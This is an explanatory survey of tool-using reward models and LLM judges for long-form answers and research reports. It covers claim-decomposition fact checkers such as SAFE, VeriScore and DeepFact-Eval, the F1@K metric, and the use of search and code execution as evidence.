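# Tool-using reward models as judges of long-form language model output

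## Why long answers are hard to judge

A tool-using reward model is a language model that rates the answers of other language models and can search, read sources or run code before judging them. Developers want such models because language models now write at length. A *long-form response* runs to several paragraphs or more, makes many claims and has no single correct wording. A *deep research report* is a long, cited report that a language model agent writes after searching many sources. Nobody can grade text like this against an answer key, so a person or a model has to read and judge it. Developers use these judgments to compare models, pick the best of several drafts and train models. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

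### People, LLM judges and reward models

Human judgment has long been the reference standard, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) points out that it is slow and costly, and that human raters often disagree. An *LLM judge* is cheaper: a developer prompts a language model to score or compare responses from the supplied text alone, without tools. A *reward model* scores or ranks responses so that developers can use its verdicts to select outputs or train another model. An LLM judge also serves as a reward model when its verdicts are used to train another model, so the two categories overlap.

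Suppose someone asks how the Suez Canal came about and how it affected world trade, and gets two five-paragraph answers. Answer A is plain and correctly says the canal opened in 1869. Answer B is better written and better organized, but it gives the opening year as 1859, when digging began. *Pointwise judging* scores each answer separately, say 7 for A and 8 for B. *Pairwise judging* shows the judge both answers and asks which is better. The *reference label* is the verdict that testers treat as correct, based on either human judgment or how they built the data. If the test is about accuracy, the label here is A. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the label. A judge that matches on 70 of 100 such pairs has 70% agreement, and guessing gives 50% on balanced pairs.

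The order of two answers can affect a judge's choice more than it should. To test for this, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran every pair in both orders in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. On pairs of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times, and so reversed its choice, in 78.7% of cases, compared with 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6.

Reward models come in two kinds, which Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, call scalar and generative. A scalar reward model, or sequence classifier, is a language model with an added layer that returns one number. Developers usually train it on pairs, with the loss

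L = −log σ( r(q, x_w) − r(q, x_l) ),

averaged over the training data. Here q is the question, x_w the preferred response, x_l the other one, r the model's score, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the loss about 0.37; with the scores the other way round the loss is about 1.17, and training pushes them apart in the right direction. Nothing in the formula refers to facts. Any feature that goes along with the raters' preference lowers the loss, good structure as much as a correct date.

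A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often with reasons, and its accuracy depends a good deal on how the verdict is requested. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He et al., 2026) mostly uses groups of one good response and three worse ones. GPT-4o reached 60.9% accuracy when given the responses together and asked to choose the best, but only 41.1% when it scored each one separately. In separate scoring, it often gave different responses the same score, and the test counted ties as errors. Scalar models rarely produce ties because their scores are finely graded.

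### What length adds

An error is usually a small part of a long answer, like the one wrong digit in Answer B's five paragraphs. To find out how much length and position hide such errors, Huang and colleagues generated responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and made two versions of each. They inserted false statements into one version and true statements of the same kind at the same spots in the other, about one for every 1,000 tokens. The correct verdict was therefore known without relying on anyone's opinion.

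GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones, even though those contained more errors to find. It also did worse on errors in the middle of a response than on errors at the beginning or end. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters was less affected by length, but it was most accurate on errors near the end. The test covered only two models, one of them from 2024, so I would not expect length and error position to affect current judges in exactly the same way.

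How much a missed error matters depends on what the verdict is for. In a pairwise comparison, a judge can overlook several errors and still pick the better answer. Certifying every claim is much harder. A judge that labels each claim correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all ten claims of a short answer right about 60% of the time. It gets all 200 claims of a report right about once in 28,500 tries.

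Good prose makes errors in a long answer harder to see. Chen and colleagues describe a question about simulating an external electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. One response spent about 12,000 tokens on syntax and general background and only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max, an LLM judge, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models' answers to the qualifying exam for the Polish National Appeal Chamber. Factual correctness averaged 72% and legal reasoning stayed below 40%, but the fluent, professional tone could mask these faults. Another language model's grades differed substantially from those of the human experts.

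*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested, with seven models on five benchmarks, whether the justification a model gives for its answer helps a rater tell if the answer is right. Larger models and further training produced many more correct answers, but the justifications became no more useful to raters, particularly when the answer was wrong. Rewording the justifications did not help either, but adding outside information did. The tasks were mathematics and factual questions, so I am guessing that the results extend to long reports, though I think the guess is reasonable.

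### Facts outside the judge's memory

A judge without tools can check a claim only against the supplied text and what it learned in training. That knowledge has gaps in specialist fields and goes out of date. For instance, if medical guidelines changed after training, the judge may prefer an answer that follows the old ones. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes this risk for guidelines in general.

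Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how missing evidence affects a judge by changing only what the judge could read. In one of their cases, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they do not answer the question. The judge read this cautious reply without the passages in three separate runs and found nothing wrong with it. When it could also read the passages, it flagged the error, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

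The same gap appeared on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against source documents. Kumar and his co-authors report balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag, so chance is 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Judges that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest did not close the gap.

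This is good evidence that judges need sources, but weaker evidence that a search tool would help, because the experimenters gave the judge the right document and a search tool would have to find it. A short passage may be enough, since the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's recall (the share of real errors it caught). However, on news summaries, a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

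Judges also do not always follow the evidence they have. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the judge's instructions with a different one and told the judge to grade by the replacement. The judge tended to grade by its stored knowledge when the replacement contradicted it. The problem almost disappeared when the two agreed, so the judges were able to follow the instruction. A tool-using judge could presumably retrieve the right passage and still grade by its stored knowledge.

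*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) observes that many human raters, like AI judges, struggle to judge long factual answers reliably. Deep research reports are even harder to judge, because one report may contain hundreds of claims and a single claim can take hours to verify, according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). PhD-level specialists working without assistance on reports in their own fields correctly labelled only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims.

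### Two kinds of judge, in symbols

You and colleagues write the judge without tools as a single function:

y = J(x, C).

A judge J reads a response (or pair of responses) x and the supplied context C, then returns a verdict y. C holds the question and perhaps a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring the response one by one. If, for example, the year a canal opened is not in x, C or J's weights, more reasoning inside J cannot produce it. Kumar and colleagues tie this limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

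A *tool-using judge* repeats a cycle before it decides:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t)
o_t = Ω(a_t)
s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)
y = g(s_T)

In the canal example, the starting state s_0 contains the question and both answers. The rule π picks an action a_0, such as a search for the opening date. The outside world, Ω, returns an observation o_0, perhaps an encyclopedia passage with the year 1869. The update u adds the passage to the state, which becomes s_1. The judge may then look up something else. After T steps, g turns the final state into a verdict. The number of steps can be fixed in advance, or the judge can stop when it has enough evidence.

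The survey's definition is somewhat wider than tool use. It also includes judges that examine one another's reasons without consulting an outside source, but not judges that only repeat the same overall scoring and take a vote. A tool-using judge differs from J(x, C) because some of its actions bring in outside evidence, by search, code execution or other means. The formulas don't guarantee the quality of that evidence. The search may return an irrelevant page, or π may never select the claim that is wrong. A judge can check every claim in an answer that makes five, but for an answer that makes 300 it needs many more steps or a good way of choosing which claims to check.

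### From short answers to reports

Tool-using judges began with short answers. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, a reward model with access to simple tools. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced Search Augmented Fact Evaluation (SAFE), which uses search to check the facts in long answers. Reward models that learn to call tools by reinforcement learning, such as OpenReward, followed in 2025. During training, these models try out sequences of tool calls and are rewarded for correct verdicts.

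Themis has seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, a Wikipedia lookup and Google search. It first writes a thought about whether it needs a tool, then an action, which is the tool call with its arguments. The result comes back as an observation, and Themis writes a rationale that draws the evidence together. A final layer turns this record into a scalar reward. Li and colleagues trained the model on the pairwise loss above combined with the standard next-token prediction loss, so that it learned to write the tool calls as well as score the answers.

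Themis, trained on all the tools together, averaged 93.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for a reward model on the same base, Vicuna-7B. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9% on translation and from 84.0% to 100% on calendar questions, but fell from 72.4% to 64.9% on questions for Google search. Training on search alone did improve accuracy on those questions, from 65.1% to 76.1%. Search is the tool that matters most for long factual answers, and it was the least dependable of the seven. Unlike a calculator, which returns the answer, a search engine returns pages that the judge still has to interpret.

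The answers in these tests were also very short. The table compares them with those in later collections. Li and colleagues built the TARA dataset for Themis, and Chen and colleagues built the LongJudgeBench benchmark.

| Test data | Mean tokens per response | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| TARA | 52 | Hu and colleagues |
| RewardBench | 93 | Hu and colleagues |
| RewardBench | 195 (median 115) | Chen and colleagues |
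| OpenReward's own test data | 601 | Hu and colleagues |
| Long-form RewardBench | 3,208 for preferred responses, 2,741 for the others | Huang, He and colleagues |
| LongJudgeBench | 9,250 | Chen and colleagues |

The two response lengths reported for RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, differ by a factor of two. Hu and colleagues list about 2,000 items and Chen and colleagues list 8,108, so they probably measured different portions of the data. They may also have split words into tokens differently. RewardBench's responses are short by either measure. At the usual rate of about three quarters of an English word per token, 93 tokens are about 70 words, 601 are about 450, and 9,250 are nearly 7,000. "Long-form" can therefore mean a few paragraphs in one paper and a twenty-page document in another.

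A result at one of these lengths may not hold at the next. Chen and colleagues divided each of their six datasets into four groups by length and ran four LLM judges on them without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally declined with length on three of the datasets, including one of the two collections of deep research reports. On the other collection, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group. Accuracy did not decline for creative writing, and some judges did better on the longer texts. The task also changes with length. A judge of a research report has to consider whether the sections agree with one another and whether the report covers its subject in enough depth, questions that hardly arise for a 70-word reply.

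## Checking a response claim by claim

A *claim checker* is a tool-using judge that splits a response into claims and labels each one using evidence it retrieves. With one search, a judge can check whether the Suez Canal opened in 1859, but not whether a five-page answer about the canal is accurate. Unlike an overall score, the labels also show where an answer goes wrong. Many claim checkers follow the pattern of SAFE, which Wei and colleagues described in *Long-form factuality in large language models*.

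### SAFE step by step

A language model carries out every step of SAFE except the search itself. Suppose Answer B from the canal example contains the sentence "It opened in 1859, and Ferdinand de Lesseps founded the company that dug it." SAFE would proceed like this:

1. Split the sentence into short facts: "It opened in 1859" and "Ferdinand de Lesseps founded the company that dug it."
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone. "It" becomes "the Suez Canal".
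3. Discard any fact that has no bearing on the question.
4. Search Google for each remaining fact, with up to five queries.
5. Label the fact as supported or not supported. Pages that give the year as 1869 should lead to "not supported" for the first fact.
6. Count the labels and turn them into a score for the whole response.

Checking one fact takes up to 13 calls to a model or a search engine, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Rewriting the fact and checking its relevance take one call each. The five queries take ten, because a model writes each query before Google runs it, and the verdict takes one.

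Splitting a response into claims is difficult. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists four properties of a good atomic claim: it contains one indivisible fact, keeps the meaning of the original, is worth verifying and makes sense without its surroundings. Dividing a sentence into smaller claims can destroy part of its meaning. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory contributed to the reputation.

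Splitting too finely also distorts the count. SAFE counted one phrase in a text about Longwood House as four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

SAFE includes the rewriting step because it searches the whole web. FActScore, an earlier method for checking biographies, compares each claim with a single Wikipedia article, so the pronoun in "His notable film credits include *The Game*" causes no trouble. The sentence is useful as a Google query only if a name replaces "his".

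SAFE's relevance check can remove relevant claims. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that it removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the building dates of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles. The fact-checking tool in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* copies SAFE but leaves this check out. It looks up every fact in both responses, and a language model then decides which facts matter most for the comparison.

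### VeriScore and later variations

VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that a search could plausibly settle. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state and includes the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The extraction model reads the user's question and up to three sentences before the current one, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. That makes SAFE's separate rewriting and relevance steps unnecessary. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

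Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. SAFE's lists contained statements such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". The comparison favoured VeriScore somewhat, because the experimenters told the raters to look for verifiable content and switched off SAFE's relevance check to save money. Still, VeriScore adapts to the kind of text. It found about two claims per sentence in biographies and about three per hundred sentences in short stories. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

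Other checkers change the search or the order of the steps. *FactBench* (2024) has the model write queries over several rounds and shows it the earlier queries and results each time. *VeriFact* (2025) paraphrases the query in two rounds and keeps the five most relevant passages from the pages it finds. *VeriFastScore* (2025) starts from VeriScore's definition of a claim but trains one model to extract and label all the claims together. EAVer, the checker that Zheng and colleagues trained, groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and writes short notes on the results to reuse for later claims.

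### What the labels mean

A claim marked "unsupported" is usually one that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted. In the VeriScore study, human annotators compared 320 claims with their search results and marked 55% as supported, 42% as inconclusive and only 2.8% as contradicted. Song and colleagues therefore merged "inconclusive" and "contradicted" into a single "unsupported" label. They also checked 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to check, and a full web page confirmed one. More searching on the other 12 found only one weak contradiction. A low score from such a checker may mean that an answer contains many errors, or that it discusses things that search snippets rarely mention.

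Checkers also make the opposite mistake of accepting unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues measured how often several checkers did this, using claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported. On FaStFact-Bench, a collection of long answers, SAFE accepted 65.6% of these claims, VeriScore 50.3% and EAVer 35.9%. The team gives the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so a model can easily misread the year.

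Because of these differences, a precision figure is hard to interpret without the name of the checker. In *FactReasoner* (2025), the average share of supported claims in one model's answers about books ranged from 34% to 72%, depending on the checker. The checker with the lowest figure found almost no contradictions but left about 14 claims per answer undecided. Researchers should compare models' precision figures only when they come from the same checker.

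### Combining the labels with F1@K

The obvious score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. On precision alone, however, an answer with one true claim beats an answer with 50 claims and one mistake. SAFE therefore adds a measure of how much the answer tells the reader:

P = S / (S + N)
R_K = min(S / K, 1)
F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

S is the number of supported claims, N is the number of unsupported claims, and K is the number of supported claims that the tester thinks a reader wants. F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R_K, so it is low if either is low. Ordinary recall would be the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, but *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that listing all of them is infeasible for an open question.

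Take a short answer with 20 supported claims and no errors, and a long one with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported.

| Answer | Precision | F1@K with K = 20 | F1@K with K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 20 supported, 0 unsupported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Long: 40 supported, 10 unsupported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Raising K from 20 to 40 changes the winner from the short answer to the long one, so the ranking can depend on the judgment about desirable length that K represents. The formula penalizes an answer for each supported claim it falls short of K and gives no further credit for coverage above K.

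Song and colleagues set K for each type of question to the median number of claims in the responses they had collected, which was 11 for ordinary chat prompts and 32 for one set of factual questions. This is practical, but it makes the target length depend on the models being tested. If a tester added several wordy models, the median would rise and the same concise answer would score lower. In Song and colleagues' results, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and another 56.0. They attribute the lower score to shorter responses, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16.

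Padding also raises the score. If the long answer in the table gained ten true but trivial claims, its precision would rise to 0.83 and its F1@40 to 0.91. For a deep research report, the coverage term may have no effect. A report with 200 supported claims is past every value of K above, so its score depends only on precision.

### DeepFact-Eval and research reports

SAFE and VeriScore work best when a snippet states the fact being checked. Claims in a research report often depend on details deep inside a paper, or on several papers together. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to check such claims. It gives one verdict per sentence instead of splitting the sentence into facts.

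One of their test sentences concerns a study of 245 people learning languages with the app Duolingo. The original report had said that grit, or perseverance, was among the factors associated with better listening scores, and that motivation and age also played roles. The experimenters altered the sentence to make grit the primary factor, with little influence from the other two. DeepFact-Eval would handle the altered sentence in these stages:

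1. Read the whole report to find out what the sentence refers to, such as which study "that study" is.
2. Plan up to five broad queries that approach the subject from different directions.
3. Retrieve documents through Google and summarize them.
4. Ask follow-up questions about each document, for instance whether motivation or age also predicted the scores.
5. Give a verdict with reasons, or return to the second stage if the evidence is insufficient. The published tests allowed two rounds.

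The follow-up questions matter because a summary might say only that grit predicted listening scores, which would seem to confirm the altered sentence.

DeepFact-Bench, the accompanying benchmark, contains 944 sentences from 20 reports. The test portion has 621 sentences from 15 reports in five fields, and the researchers planted errors in 120 of them. Of the other 501, 27% were unsupported, which leaves about 59% of the test sentences supported. The 27% is probably higher than the error rate of an average report, because the researchers favoured important sentences and ones that an earlier checker had doubted.

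With GPT-4.1 as its underlying model, DeepFact-Eval labelled 83.4% of the sentences correctly. That was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE and 14.3 higher than GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that the team used as a checker. The table also includes FIRE, which keeps searching until its confidence in a verdict is high enough. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. It gives ranges because the published accuracies imply a slightly higher share of supported sentences, about 62%, than the label counts do.

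| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences wrongly flagged | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59.4% | 79–82% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63.0% | 76–79% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 41.7% | 58–63% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1.1% | 19–29% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 76–79% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8.1% | 79–82% |

SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE did no better than a checker that called every sentence supported, which would score about 59%. SAFE and VeriScore caught about as many unsupported sentences as DeepFact-Eval did, but they also flagged most of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every sentence, including sentences whose sources only discussed the same topic.

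SAFE's trouble here may come partly from how the test combined its labels. SAFE labels individual facts, and the experimenters counted a sentence as unsupported if any fact in it failed. If a sentence contains four true facts and a checker has an independent 20% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has a 59% chance of flagging the sentence. The combination rule might also help explain why SAFE flagged too much on DeepFact-Bench and accepted too much on FaStFact-Bench, where scoring was fact by fact, though the two benchmarks also used different kinds of text. Error rates on one collection don't reliably predict error rates on another.

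There are two more reasons to be cautious about the margins. First, the experts who set the labels revised them over three rounds of reviewing an automated checker's verdicts, and in two of those rounds the checker was DeepFact-Eval. The experts could reject its arguments, but the labels may still be biased towards its interpretation of the evidence. Second, the test covers only 15 reports. When Huang and colleagues resampled the reports, the 95% interval for the lead over GPT-Researcher ran from 7.4 to 23.3 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of reports, but its size is uncertain.

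They also tested DeepFact-Eval on three older collections. It matched 84.6% of the labels on SciFact, which tests scientific claims against paper abstracts, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from model answers. On ExpertQA, which contains sentences from model answers to experts' questions, it matched only 55%. The team then re-examined disagreements and attributed many to faulty or ambiguous labels, which raised the estimated accuracy to 94.7% on SciFact and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. On ExpertQA, experts relabelled 30 disputed sentences without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

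The corrected figures are probably too high. Nobody re-examined the cases where the checker and the original label agreed, and some of those may be shared mistakes. The SciFact estimate also relies on few cases. Experts preferred the checker's reading in 4 of the 10 disputes they could resolve, and the team applied that rate to 17 disputes.

### How errors add up

Even a good checker can raise more false alarms than correct flags when most claims are true. Suppose a report contains 60 claims, 3 of them false, and a checker catches 80% of false claims but wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average, it will raise 3 × 0.80 = 2.4 correct flags and 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 false alarms.

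In general, if p is the share of claims that are false, c the share of false claims that the checker catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f).

With these rates for c and f, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 6% of the claims are false. If 27% were false, as among the unaltered sentences in DeepFact-Bench, about 86% of the flags would be right. A checker that does well on a benchmark with many errors can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a careful report.

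The assumed 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 wrongly flagged 8.1% of supported sentences. At that rate, it would raise about 4.6 false alarms on the 60 claims, and only about a third of its flags would be right. SAFE would raise about 34 false alarms at its rate on the same benchmark.

These errors do less harm in a pairwise comparison. Suppose a second report of 60 claims contains six false ones. The checker would flag about 7.5 claims in it, compared with 5.3 in the first report. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the worse report would get more flags roughly three times in four. With 300 claims in each report and the same proportions of errors, it would get more flags over 19 times in 20, because chance differences tend to even out over many claims. Longer reports are therefore easier for a developer to rank, but each flag is as likely to be wrong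 as before, so the extra length doesn't help a reader who needs to know which sentences to believe. In practice, the checker's mistakes are not independent. If it misreads one source that ten claims rely on, it may get all ten wrong.

### What the split loses

A claim can change meaning when it is taken out of context. Factcheck-Bench includes the claim "Lawson was first established in 1975", which is true of the Japanese company, but the brand dates back to an American dairy store of 1939. The benchmark labels the claim true and DeepFact-Eval judged it false. Without the original context, neither verdict is clearly wrong. Reading the entire report, as DeepFact-Eval does with research reports, should prevent many such disagreements. Reading only a few sentences around the claim will not help if the report names the company only in its introduction.

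Claims that pass individually may still contradict each other. A report might value a market at $4 billion in its second section and $7 billion in its fifth, and a search might find a page to support each figure. A checker that handles the claims separately would accept both. EAVer groups claims about the same subject, but its training and scores depend on the labels of individual claims, so nothing directly rewards it for noticing the conflict.

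Checking each claim does not detect omissions. An account of a drug might describe its benefits correctly but never mention a dangerous side effect, and every claim would still be labeled "supported". F1@K does not solve this problem because it counts supported claims whether or not they are the ones a reader needs. A tester can measure coverage properly with a list of the required facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) does this by giving the model a set of claims to include and setting K to the size of the set. For an open research question, a person or a model would first have to write the list.

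Finally, F1@K gives every claim the same weight. If 59 of 60 claims are correct, precision is 98%, even if the remaining claim is the report's main conclusion. Huang and colleagues grade importance on a five-point scale, from irrelevant claims to "backbone" claims whose removal would break the argument. They use the grades to choose which sentences to annotate, but benchmark accuracy still counts each chosen sentence equally. A score weighted by importance would be more informative, though the weights would be judgments that could also be wrong.

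### Support from a citation and truth

Many tests of research reports check whether the cited source supports a claim. This takes less work than searching the wider literature, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests financial research, found that 10 to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. In one of its examples, a report said that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited government page gave the date as 3 November. In another, a report put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, but cited a web page that apparently never existed. A citation check should fail both claims, although the second is true.

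A claim can also match its source and still be wrong or out of date. SciFact includes the claim that attention-deficit medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, which it labels as true and supports with an abstract. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up had reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Those studies covered a broader range of conditions, so they do not flatly refute the older finding, but checking the claim only against the original abstract would miss them.

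"Factuality" can mean either that the cited sources support a claim or that the claim is correct. *Nomad* (2026) uses the first meaning and gives a claim without a citation 0.3 out of 1, whether or not it is true. *DailyReport* (2026) uses the second, measuring the share of claims that a checker finds correct after considering the cited pages together with new search results. It measures agreement with the citations separately. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare a report's sentences with the notes and source list that the agent compiled, without needing to open any outside page. This can show where the agent distorted its own material, but not whether the material was right.

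*CompareDR* (2026) separates the questions by giving each claim two verdicts. The citation verdict uses only the sources the report cited for the claim, while the fact verdict may use any evidence the checker has gathered. Under its instructions, failure to retrieve a page does not count as a contradiction. The Ansys claim could therefore get a passing fact verdict even though its citation led to no usable source.

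Both verdicts still depend on whether the sources are reliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that followed the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, and to the source's reliability.

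## Search and code execution as sources of evidence

Search supplies facts that neither the response nor the judge's training contains. A claim checker needs it to find out when the Suez Canal opened, for example. Code answers questions that can be settled from the text itself or by running something, such as counts, arithmetic and the behaviour of a program. A few lines of code can check whether an answer keeps to a 500-word limit without any search.

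### What each tool can establish

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained TIR-Judge, a judge that writes and runs Python code before giving its verdict. In one test case, a user asks for an all-capitals letter to a friend containing at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge's code counted 58 Os in Response A and 60 in Response B, but found that B was not entirely in capitals, so the judge chose A.

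Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was trained from, judged the same pair without code. It counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B and concluded that both letters failed. It then chose B, partly on the grounds that B had more Os, which contradicted its own count.

The code settled only two requirements and gave no information about whether the letter was friendly or worth reading. In a research report, code can also make only narrow checks, but there may be many of them. Suppose a report says that a company's revenue rose from $40 million to $50 million, "an increase of 20%". Code shows that the increase is 25%. Only a search can show whether the revenue figures are right, and if one of them is wrong, the corrected percentage is wrong too.

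A survey by You et al. recorded which tools 34 judges could use. Half of them (17) could run code, 13 could search the web and eight could search a fixed collection. Counting each type of tool once per judge, the survey listed 60 entries, and the other 22 were for more specialized tools, such as image models, equation solvers and translators. According to the survey's lists, 18 judges could search the web, a fixed collection or both, and only eight combined search with code execution. The sample includes judges of images, mathematics and software, so it doesn't show how common each tool is among judges of long-form responses.

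### Deciding when to call a tool

The survey describes four ways of choosing tools. One is to use fixed rules that assign a tool to each type of claim. For example, a developer might send every percentage in a report to a code interpreter and every date to a search engine. This is predictable, but a claim that fits none of these types may go unchecked.

A judge can also start from the text alone and search only when its evidence seems weak, as OpenReward does. This saves searches, but it depends on the judge detecting gaps in its own knowledge. For example, a judge that assigns high confidence to the wrong opening year for a canal is unlikely to look it up.

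Some judges use each result to choose the next step. For example, after finding a page that dates the start of digging on a canal to 1859, a judge might search for the date when ships first passed through it. Other judges use active probing, which creates an observation that did not exist before. To check a report's claim that a program rejects negative numbers, the judge can run the program with one.

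Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how well language models make this choice. The models were answering questions and not judging answers. The researchers ran each question once without the tool and once with the tool required, and defined the tool's utility for question x as

Δ(x) = s_AT(x) − s_NT(x).

Here s_AT is the score when the model always uses the tool, and s_NT is the score without it. Both range from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 0.6 without search and 0.8 with it, the utility is the difference, 0.2. In a third run, the model chose whether to use the tool.

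The table shows results for 500 requests to describe people, places or other entities that came up in real chat logs. The percentages are the share of requests for which the model searched.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
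| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched, although searching would have raised its score by 0.13. GPT-OSS-120B searched too rarely. The last column shows the better of two results, chosen after both are known, so it is an upper limit that no model could be expected to reach, and some of its advantage is probably luck.

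Searching also made some good answers worse. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's factuality scores into low, middle and high bands. With search, 44% of the 350 answers that had scored low or middle without it moved up at least one band, but 32% of the 150 that had scored high moved down. Part of that fall may be chance, since answers that happened to score well once tend to do worse on a second attempt, but searching for everything is still not a safe default for a judge.

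One remedy is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the model needs help. In these tests, it was generally more accurate than the model's own reports of its knowledge. Similar classifiers could not reliably predict whether a search would help, which is harder to predict because it depends on the search engine's results as well as the model's knowledge.

### A frozen index or the live web

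A judge can search the live web or a frozen index, which is a saved collection of documents. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) mostly used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 August 2025. With a copy like this, a tester can send the same query next year and get the same passages, so any change in the verdict comes from the judge, not the search results.

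The drawback is that a judge relying on this copy in October 2026 would find nothing about the previous 14 months. It might also mark a correct new figure as wrong because the index still has the old one. This would be a serious fault when judging a report on current events, but would hardly matter for a history of the Suez Canal.

Some frozen collections also come with labels that show which documents contain the evidence for each question. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents labeled by people. A tester can therefore tell whether a model failed to find the evidence or found it and failed to use it. Nobody has a complete list of such documents for the live web.

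Live search gives current information, but the results can change from one run to the next. Wu and colleagues sent queries to Google and gave the model up to five results. They repeated the entity-description task with three other search services, Perplexity, Brave and Tavily, and the results were consistent. This suggests the average effect of search does not depend much on the provider. Individual answers could still have changed a lot, with gains and losses cancelling out.

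A judge can also change its verdict on identical evidence, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a judge prefers Answer A with probability p each time, the chance that two independent runs disagree is

2p(1 − p).

If a judge has a 0.9 probability of preferring the correct response, A, each time it runs, two independent runs will disagree 18% of the time. On a benchmark of 1,000 such pairs, the judge's agreement with the correct answers would still stay close to 90%, usually within two points. The benchmark score can therefore be stable even when many individual verdicts are not. This instability matters little to someone comparing two models over 1,000 questions, but a lot to someone who wants a verdict on one report.

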